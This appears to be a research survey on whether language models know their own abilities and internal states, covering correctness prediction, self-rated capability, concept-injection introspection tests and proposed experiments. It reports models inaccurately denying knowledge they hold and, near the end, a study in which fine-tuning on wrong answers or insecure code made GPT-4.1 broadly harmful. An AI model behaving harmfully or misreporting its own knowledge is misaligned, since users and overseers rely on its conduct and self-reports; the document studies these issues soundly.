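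Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained both to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, without seeing Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen's were correct 78.2 percent of the time. The two models were also about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about whether they are correct.

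Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Llama's average score on MMLU was 78.3 percent, so a predictor that always answered "yes" would have been about as accurate as either model. If neither model beats that predictor, their near tie shows little about which has better information. AUROC would be a fairer measure because a constant answer scores only 0.5 on it.

Xiao and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the right and wrong answers of eight models together. It predicted each model's correctness better than a copy trained on that model's results alone, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.04 in AUROC. If these predictions depended mainly on private facts about each model, the other seven models' results shouldn't have helped so consistently.

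Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the outsider test can miss real self-knowledge. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three small models in their main experiments had matching outcomes on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions. An outsider with a good signal about its own success could therefore use it to predict the other model's success.

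Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using models' internal activity as they read the question. Across all the questions, a model's own activity was generally no better at predicting its success than another model's activity. The researchers then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5 percent in all nine comparisons. It still had no advantage on maths questions.

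Keeping only the disagreements biases the comparison slightly, because any signal the outsider has about its own success is now misleading. This may inflate the 5 percent. But the outsider could be misled this way only if it had a signal specific to itself, so the factual result still suggests that such signals exist.

The maths result is more relevant to ratings of rationality, because working through a guessing game is more like solving a maths problem than recalling a fact. These models seem to have some private information about what they remember, but the probes found none about how well they will reason. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, although one with 32 billion showed the same overall trends.

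### What models learn from their own results

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when it is trained to judge itself. They had ten small open models predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They measured accuracy as the probability a model assigned to the right option.

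Before training, the models' estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, even though the test questions came from categories left out of training. The method of collecting estimates also changed, from numbers the models wrote to a probe's readings of their internal activity, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

The trained estimates turned out to follow two different things. One was accuracy. The other was consistency, which is how strongly the model favours a single option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues calculate it as 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. These are three made-up cases with four options:

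| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On medical questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It gave high estimates to many questions like the one in the last row, where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher for accuracy (0.99) than for consistency (0.84).

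The difference seems to come from how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic categories were much alike, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their results in science or medicine, their estimates followed consistency there too. Consistency also emerged earlier in training and carried over to every subject.

Yax and colleagues compare using consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on its own internal state. They compare using accuracy to third-person knowledge. After seeing thousands of examples of its own arithmetic, a model has learned how well it does arithmetic, much as an outside observer could.

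Both kinds of estimate contain information about the particular model, which gives the self-knowledge reading some support. An estimate based on what a model has learned about its arithmetic would go out of date if its arithmetic changed, while one based on the consistency of its answers could change along with them. But consistency can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. If a rating of rationality were based on consistency, a model with a consistent bias would rate itself as highly as one that reasoned well. The experiment also had no outside predictor for comparison, so some of the consistency may have been predictable from the questions alone.

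### Facts that models deny knowing

Models that haven't had this kind of training can greatly overstate or understate what they know. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They wanted to know whether people who test a model's forecasts on past events can trust it when it denies knowing the outcome.

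Each model chose a value from three or four options. In a separate question, it chose again and labeled its answer as known or guessed. GPT-5 got 76 percent right but labeled only 38 percent as known.

Those two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the claims cover all the facts, while the accuracy leaves out the many figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Some right answers are also lucky guesses. The third column below is a new calculation that corrects for luck, assuming that a model either knows a fact or guesses with a 27 percent chance of being right.

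| Model | Right | Known, after allowing for luck | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

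After the correction, GPT-5 still underrates its knowledge, but by less. The correction also makes Llama look much more overconfident, since Llama claimed to know about twice as much as it apparently did. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 percent of the facts but did little better than chance.

GPT-5 may also have applied a strict standard for knowing something. The gap between how often it was right and how often it claimed to know the answer was widest for share prices, at 59 percent against 5 percent. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the right figure, 55.51. A person who half remembered the price might do the same, because recognising a number in a short list is easier than recalling it to the cent.

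The models' claims were somewhat informative. GPT-5 was right 34 percentage points more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it denied knowing it. Part of this gap came from the facts' dates, since a model can claim to know old facts and deny knowing recent ones without checking whether it knows any of them. When Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period, the gap fell to 18 points. It was 39 points for GPT-4o and only 8 for DeepSeek.

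Llama seems to have based its claims of knowledge on a learned cutoff date rather than a check of its own memory. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know facts from as late as early 2023, closer to the December 2023 cutoff that its developer states.

Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were a date just before each outcome. With this instruction, GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome 1 percent of the time, down from 39 percent, while its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent. GPT-5 may simply have been following the instruction. Even so, one line of text could remove nearly all its claims of knowledge without removing the knowledge, much as a line with a false name could reverse a model's preferences.

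### Delegating instead of rating

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) studies what models know about themselves through their choices, without asking them. The approach comes from animal research in which an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how often a simulated teammate answers questions correctly. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, and the goal is to get as many right as possible between them. Ackerman tests the model on all the questions beforehand to check whether it passes the teammate the ones it would get wrong.

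A model could also do this by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman adjusts the results for surface signs of difficulty and for an estimate of each question's actual difficulty, which partly serves the same purpose as comparing the model with an outsider. After these adjustments, the correlations for the 17 models were about 0.3 to 0.5 at most and varied across question sets. Newer models generally did better, but many still relied heavily on how hard a question looked, sometimes instead of any internal signal.

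*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, scores models from 0 to 1. A model scores 0 if its passes are unrelated to which questions it would get wrong, and 1 if it passes on exactly those questions. The best score was 0.32, before any adjustment for difficulty. With that score, a model that would get half the questions right and passes on half of them chooses correctly between answering and passing 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

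The interim report also separates this skill from a general tendency to answer or pass. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on too few. The general pattern was the same when the model had no teammate and could only skip a question, so misjudging the teammate probably didn't cause it. A model can therefore act modestly or boldly for reasons largely unrelated to how well it can spot its own mistakes.

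Knowing how well one will answer also seems to be a different skill from knowing what one will answer. In another of Ackerman's games, the model learns that its earlier answer was wrong and has to choose a different one without seeing the first. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini anticipated their own answers on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. Yet in the interim report, GPT-4.1 did surprisingly badly at the Delegate Game.

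These results are probably the best evidence that models use some information about themselves when they decide what to do. The effect is modest, though, and Ackerman can't rule out that developers' later training taught the models which kinds of question they tend to get right. The results also concern individual questions, and a model could know roughly which of its answers are unreliable without knowing how it compares with other models or people.

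### How good do models think they are overall?

Variengien tested the broader kind of self-assessment by having recent models estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They tended to put themselves too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave an estimate similar to that of Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smallest tier, although Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

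Without a system prompt, both models can identify themselves as Claude but not as a particular Claude model, so comparing them comes close to changing a model's ability while keeping its name the same. Their ratings hardly differ even though their abilities differ a great deal, as one would expect if the ratings came from the name or from a general idea of what an AI can do.

Variengien also gave models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes they did make came from working out where their training data ended and assuming they were a model released after that date, which an outsider could also have inferred from the same date.

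Variengien describes these as quick experiments, and the index is an awkward scale for them. To estimate its score, a model has to know how other models score as well as how capable it is, and its training data can't include scores for models released after the data ends. A model that tests itself on tasks it chooses may also learn little, because it could solve all of them and still not know how it would do on harder ones. Asking models to estimate their success on specific tasks would avoid the problem with the scale, but the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* erred in the opposite direction on those estimates.

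### Ranking high and scoring low

Models can underestimate themselves and still, as Kim found, place AIs above humans and tend to place their own kind slightly above other AIs, because a model can underrate everyone else too. Suppose a model would score 90 on a test, other models 80 and people 50. If it believes the scores are 70, 60 and 45, it underrates itself by 20 points but still correctly ranks itself first.

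GPT-5 shows something like this combination. In Kim's game it predicted far better strategic reasoning from AIs than from humans, but it greatly underestimated its own recall of facts tied to specific dates, such as share prices. These results don't contradict each other, because strategic reasoning and recall are different abilities.

Variengien suggests that a model's view of itself may come less from its own behaviour than from outside evidence, such as text about earlier leading models. This hypothesis could explain both a high rank and a low estimate. Writers usually call the leading models of the day the most advanced and report scores that newer models soon pass. A model that learned about AI from such text could pick up both the high status and the outdated scores.

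Some independent evidence supports the part about status. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models asked to identify which model had written a text mostly guessed GPT or Claude. In their reasoning, they often associated those families with being "advanced" and with high-quality writing. That reputation would support a high self-rating by a GPT or Claude model, but it would give a model from another company reason to rate its rivals above itself.

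The claim about low estimates fits what Yax and colleagues found. Their models learned how well they did on familiar questions because training rewarded them for predicting their own results. Developers now train models on huge numbers of difficult tasks, but a model can earn a reward for solving a task without predicting whether it will succeed. It could become much more capable this way without revising the view of AI it learned from its training text.

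Training could have much the same effect if developers reward assistants for not overstating what they can do. A strong model and a weak one might then both learn to give the same cautious estimate, whatever the text about older models contained. Variengien's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and under either one, Fable's estimate would not depend on how capable Fable is.

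## Do models have access to themselves that an outsider lacks?

A model can misjudge its overall ability and still be able to observe something about itself. People often overrate their driving, but they can usually tell when they are hungry. Researchers have tested models for this kind of access by asking them to predict their own behaviour, and by changing the activity inside a network to see whether the model detects the change.

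### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that an experiment has to establish two things to show introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the model's report depends on something inside it that an outsider couldn't work out from the same input. The other is second-order representation, an internal state about another internal state rather than the task. For example, "I'm only guessing that the film was dull" is about a judgement, while "The film was dull" is about a film.

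A system could have privileged access to itself without second-order representation. A network turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer passes on to the next. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of these numbers passes a threshold. If tampering makes the numbers larger, the rule will reliably detect it, which nobody could do from the text alone. But the rule only compares the numbers' overall size with a threshold, and nothing in it represents tampering.

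Privileged access alone does little to show that a model is introspecting, because everything a model does depends on its activations. This includes tasks that we wouldn't call introspection, such as labeling a film review as negative.

Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they suggest some signs of it. A signal is more likely to mean "my processing is abnormal" if it responds to many kinds of abnormality and if the model uses it, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from its usual trigger, for instance by checking how it responds to large numbers that appear without any tampering.

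### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models on facts about their own behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do in new situations. For example, a model might have to predict whether it would pick the more profitable option if asked about charging customers for software updates. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about it, which suggests that it had information the facts didn't contain.

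The usual reply is that the model simulates its answer, "yes, charge them", and then identifies it as the profitable option. Singh and colleagues accept that this counts as privileged access, since an outsider can't get the simulated answer from the prompt. But the process only requires the model to reason about software updates, not about itself.

Lindsey mentions another objection, from researchers who found that models predict one another better the more alike they are. A model is most like itself, and the researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

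Simulation would still give a model a limited kind of self-knowledge, because the simulated answer would change if the network changed. But simulation is much less useful to a model for rating its own rationality. A model that stops after two steps in the guessing game could correctly predict by simulation that it would guess 22, but it wouldn't learn that a better reasoner would have gone further.

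Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without training the models for it. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting one of the first ten words of an answer
- predicting which side the model would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning it through
- working out which of five versions of a question led to a given answer
- writing clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the same model

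The models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning. On average, they predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, by a margin that would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

The advantage may be limited to some of the tasks. The full scores have one row for self-introspection and one for each of ten models. If the models' rows show how well they predicted one another, self-prediction beat the outsiders' average on two tasks, by 55 to 52 percent on the next words and 69 to 62 percent on the dilemmas, while outsiders did slightly better on the other two. Blandfort and Pawar also found no advantage when models predicted their own conduct. Introspect-Bench deliberately uses tasks on which different models give different answers, which makes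 prediction harder for outsiders and may explain some of the disagreement.

Naphade and colleagues had GPT 5.2 answer ethical dilemmas immediately. Separately, they had it predict, also immediately, what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. The researchers say this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

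Naphade and colleagues' own explanation weakens that conclusion. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention over more of the prompt. When they copied this attention pattern into the run in which the model answered immediately, it reproduced about 24 percent of the difference between the two runs. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request may have prompted only this closer analysis, without giving the model any access to itself. Asking a person "what would you decide if you thought it over?" could well have the same effect.

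### Reporting a preference that nobody stated

Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features of a product such as a refrigerator. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the two models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about the products can't explain the result.

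The models might have learned how to choose and, separately, a fact about how they choose, which could go out of date if their choices changed. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs that the choices and the reports had a common cause. They trained Qwen3-32B in the same way and saved it at two points. At the earlier point, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By the later point, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

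They then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model from the earlier version and one from the later, and measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In the models with accurate reports, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of the network. In the models with inaccurate reports, reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49. On a scale where 1 means that the two tasks used the parts in identical proportions, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

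This is good evidence that a model's report about itself can depend on what drives its behaviour. It doesn't establish second-order representation, because the network could store a fact about washing machines, such as "noise matters a lot for this person's washing machine", and use it both to choose and to answer questions without representing it as the model's own preference.

The earlier version also shows that a model can become good at something before it can describe what it does. Abilities that developers add by training might therefore improve for some time before the model can describe them accurately, if it ever can. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

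### When an outsider does just as well

Comșa and Shanahan don't require privileged access for introspection. On their definition, Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud wasn't introspection, because nothing inside the model had caused it. When they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, a randomness setting that a model can't see, it usually denied having one. After they explained that it did, and set it low, Gemini correctly inferred a low temperature from how consistent its answers had been. They do count this as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature had affected the text, which had then affected the report.

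Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but they learned about it the same way anyone else in the room could. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

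Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, others for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences and those of other models. They did no better than chance on either, so having written a sentence gave them no advantage.

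However, temperature was hard to detect. It acts only at the last step, when the software picks a word from the probabilities the network has calculated, so it can affect the network only through the words already picked. A model could in principle detect that the software kept picking words the model had given a low probability, which would be harder for another model to judge. None of the four seems to have done so. The result is strong evidence against temperature as an example of introspection, but weaker evidence about states that the network does contain.

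Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in experiments that are supposed to depend on those states. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model is given sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and then has to predict the labels of new sentences. Models do this fairly well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, and the classifiers did at least as well as the models. The labels were mostly predictable from the sentences, so the model didn't need information about its activations to predict them.

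The classifiers also did well in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicts a fact that the model knows, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model has to predict which of three groups its internal reaction will fall into. These are the results for two ways of measuring the reaction:

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
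| The model itself | 46% and 54% | 48% and 42% |
| A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome" | 50% and 55% | 57% and 50% |

These results show that the models didn't need privileged access, but as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the models may still have had it. The researchers also tried labels based on a random division of the sentences, which no longer matched anything in the text. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. This is a harsh test, because even a person who always knows when they are hungry couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary group of brain cells.

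*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states while their output text stays the same. A model had to repeat one sentence 50 times, received a score after each repetition, and was told to maximize the score. The score was computed from the model's activations and might, for example, reward positive sentiment. Four open models showed some statistically significant control, but the effects were small and varied across datasets. In the sentiment test, the activations became more positive even when the score rewarded negativity or was random. However, control requires more than access, since people can know that they are anxious without being able to stop.

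### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey avoids the problem of visible evidence by changing the model's activations directly. To insert the concept "bread", for instance, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was asked to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference back in while the model was answering an unrelated question. The prompt told the model that researchers could insert thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

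Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, and inserting concepts didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept.

This experiment has privileged access built in, because an outsider sees the same prompt whether or not there is an insertion. Lindsey says the experiment doesn't directly demonstrate second-order representation, but argues for it indirectly. On this argument, an urge to say "bread" would produce the word "bread", not a "yes", so something in the network must have registered the urge. But the threshold rule also turns an internal state into a "yes" without representing anything.

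#### Does the model detect tampering or just something odd?

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's main result but often answered "injected thought" on the gaslight trials too. Adding a third answer, for manipulation through the text, didn't fix this. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered "nothing". Both models' results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

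A defender of introspection can reply that a state is different from its cause. Someone can notice that their heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it. Singh and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that a genuine monitor could represent a state without knowing where it came from. They also say that a model that passed their test might still lack second-order representations. The test does show that the reports aren't specifically about tampering, though people might naturally interpret "I detect an injected thought" that way.

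#### Why do the models keep guessing "apple"?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. The percentages for noticing and naming are the highest for any layer of the network and exclude incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed an insertion | 53.9% | 31.7% |
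| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an insertion | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses had little to do with the inserted concepts. They were mostly common, pleasant and concrete things, and both models guessed "apple" most often. Lindsey had seen something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which often gave false alarms and most commonly named "apple" and "elephant".

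Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. The insertion itself probably produces the correct names, because it makes the model more likely to say the word. When they stopped the insertion before Qwen began its answer, Qwen named the right concept far less often. Lindsey's insertions continued during the answer, so the same effect could also explain why Claude named the right concepts. Lederman and Mahowald compare the pattern to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people make up explanations for their own behaviour afterwards.

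Even a model's reports of noticing an inserted thought are partly unreliable, because during an insertion it may also say yes to unrelated questions. At one setting, Qwen said yes in 29 percent of its coherent answers when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. For insertions at many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an inserted thought as to say that it had received one itself. At some layers, however, it said yes more often about itself than in any of these other cases, and Lederman and Mahowald base their claim of real detection on those layers.

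*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) gives the best reply to the idea that models detect inserted concepts without identifying them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied noticing concepts inserted earlier in its context, but measurements inside the network showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers contained 1.05 bits of information about which of nine equally likely concepts had been inserted. Perfect identification would take 3.17 bits, and detection without any identification would give 0. Lederman and Mahowald would ask how much of this comes from recognising the concept and how much from simply being pushed towards the word.

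Lindsey has another result that a general alarm can't easily explain. If a researcher writes the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it makes no sense, Claude usually says afterwards that it was an accident. If the researcher also inserts the concept "bread" into the activations just before that point, Claude more often says it meant to say the word. Inserting an unrelated concept has less effect, as does inserting "bread" only afterwards. An alarm for unusual activity should make Claude disown the word more often. Claude seems to be checking the word against something like an earlier plan, although it could do this without representing the plan as a plan.

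#### How far do the results extend?

Results vary even for the same model. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama 3.1 405B could sometimes name the right concept, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on GreaterWrong, reports no successes by Lindsey's strict criteria.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also tested how much of the models' apparent success other explanations could account for, and how that success relates to their habit of denying that they have mental states. Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that these other factors generally undermine the case for introspection but don't settle it.

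Shiller adds that outsiders can't directly test the most plausible candidates, because only the companies that make them can manipulate their activations. Defenders can therefore reasonably reply that failures in open models don't show that Claude fails in the same way. Training can also hide an ability. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Shiller answers that the researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. That seems right for the strong claims, because generic explanations already account for similar behaviour in the models that anyone can check.

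### Inference or inspection?

Much of this disagreement is about what self-knowledge is. Inspection views hold that a mind knows its own states through further states about them. Some philosophers compare these further states to an inner sense, and others to thoughts about thoughts. Singh and colleagues contrast inspection views with two less demanding ones. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. Alex Byrne holds that people can answer "do I believe that it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining.

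Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection is an inferential one. Singh and colleagues criticize only the claim that models inspect themselves, and they agree that the inferential kind is easier to achieve. The two teams could therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether to call them introspection.

The choice affects whether a model that rates its own rationality by built-in criteria can still know itself. If Carruthers is right, it can. People also judge themselves by standards they learned from others. A model could read through its own working, see that it had missed an obvious case, and conclude that it had reasoned badly. An outsider could reach the same verdict from the same text, so tests that compare a model with an outsider can't rule out this kind of self-knowledge.

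It then matters what evidence the model applies its criteria to. If it applies them to its own work, the rating should fall when the work gets worse, as the self-knowledge reading predicts, though it might still be too generous if the criteria reward the model's own style. If it applies them only to the label "AI", the rating will stay the same whatever the model can do. Such a rating may still be true, just as someone can correctly infer that they have a spleen from the fact that people have spleens. But it is based on AIs in general and gives no information about how this model differs from others.

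Byrne's method works well for beliefs and fairly well for choices. A model can find out what it would guess against "AI models like you" by working out the best guess. If it gets 0, it may expect models like itself to guess 0 too, and it will be right about itself without introspecting. This could explain some of the zeros in Kim's study, though not why some models expected their own kind to guess higher than they did.

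The same method is a poor way to judge one's own reasoning, because a model has to check whether its conclusions follow by using the reasoning that produced them. If it stopped too early in the guessing game, it will probably stop at the same place again and find nothing wrong. Good and bad reasoners could both rate themselves highly this way, so a rating that comes from looking at the world needs an outside check, such as a record of past mistakes.

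If self-knowledge requires inspection, a model's rating of its own rationality would have to come from an internal state that represents its reasoning as sound or shaky, not from a stereotype or even a fair reading of its own transcripts. None of these experiments has clearly shown such a state. Even a model that had one would learn only about its reasoning on the current problem, not how well it reasons in general or compared with people.

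For the same reason, even if a model detected every inserted concept, that wouldn't show that its rating of its own rationality was accurate. An inserted concept is a specific, brief state, and researchers know whether it is present. A rating of rationality depends on a standard and on how the model's answers compare with the right ones, which its activations may not reveal. Lindsey also found that detecting inserted concepts and recognizing that someone else had written words attributed to the model depended on different layers of the network, and concluded that several mechanisms were involved. Success at one kind of self-report is therefore only weak evidence that a model will succeed at another.

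A model could also fail all of these tests and still rate its reasoning accurately from its results. A chess player who has lost most of their games to strong opponents has a good idea of their own strength, even if they can't explain how they choose their moves. Another player might accurately describe every move they considered and still misjudge their own strength.

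## Which experiments could separate the two readings?

Both readings predict the guesses that Kim recorded, so repeating the game with more models wouldn't separate them. A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials to Lindsey's experiment to create such a difference.

Six tests could do something similar for self-ratings. Researchers have already run parts of most of them, though usually on something other than reasoning ability.

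| Test | Prediction if the rating uses self-knowledge | Prediction if the rating uses built-in criteria | Remaining loophole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model to be better or worse at a task, and keep its name | Its self-rating moves with its score, and its rating of other AIs doesn't | Its self-rating stays put, or moves together with its rating of other AIs | The training may change how the model answers any question, including questions about itself |
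| Ask for ratings under several fixed definitions of rationality | Each model gives itself low ratings where it scores badly | Models with different strengths give themselves the same ratings | The model may have read about its own test results |
| Swap the author labels on pieces of reasoning | The label "your own" helps only on tasks where the model really is better | The label helps wherever AIs have a good reputation, or everywhere | The reputation may be accurate |
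| Change the rules and the opponents' names in the guessing game | Guesses against "AI models like you" follow how the model's copies play | Guesses follow the word "AI", however the copies play | The model may work out the textbook answer and expect it from everyone |
| Give an outsider the same evidence | The model predicts its own results better than the outsider does | The outsider does equally well | The two models may be too alike for the test to show a difference |
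| Alter a representation of ability inside the network | The self-rating changes, but task performance and ratings of other AIs don't | Researchers find no such representation, or altering it changes the ratings of all AIs | The change may only push the model towards higher or lower numbers |

### Change the ability and keep the name

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a set of logic puzzles. Researchers train one copy until it solves 95 percent and another until it solves 40 percent. The training examples contain puzzles and solutions, and don't mention AI or anyone's performance. In a new conversation, each copy then estimates how many of 100 such puzzles it, a typical AI model, and a typical person would each solve.

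The question about a typical AI is an essential control, because the training may only have made the puzzles look harder. The evidence for self-knowledge is how much more the weakened copy lowers its estimate for itself than its estimate for a typical AI. If it lowers its own from 85 to 60 and the typical AI's from 84 to 59, both fall by 25 points, so the result is no evidence of self-knowledge.

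The closest experiment so far changed models' conduct instead of their ability. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models were and had them rate themselves, without showing them examples of their own behaviour. These are averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

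| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any of this training | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The average self-ratings moved in the right direction at every stage, and their rank correlation with measured harmfulness across 15 model versions was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can give useful information about their own safety. But in the table, the models retrained on correct trivia were about as harmful as the ones trained on insecure code, yet rated themselves less than half as harmful. Their ratings may have followed the direction of the latest training more closely than their behaviour.

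A more serious problem is that a model trained to give bad answers may also give bad answers about itself. "I am harmful" is a strange thing for an assistant to say, and a model that tends to say strange things could say it without any information about its own conduct. It would help to know whether these models also rated other AIs as harmful.

Changing a model's ability avoids some of this problem, especially if the training improves the model. Training a model to solve more puzzles does not teach it to give false answers about itself. To weaken a model, researchers could train it to stop reasoning early instead of training it on wrong answers.

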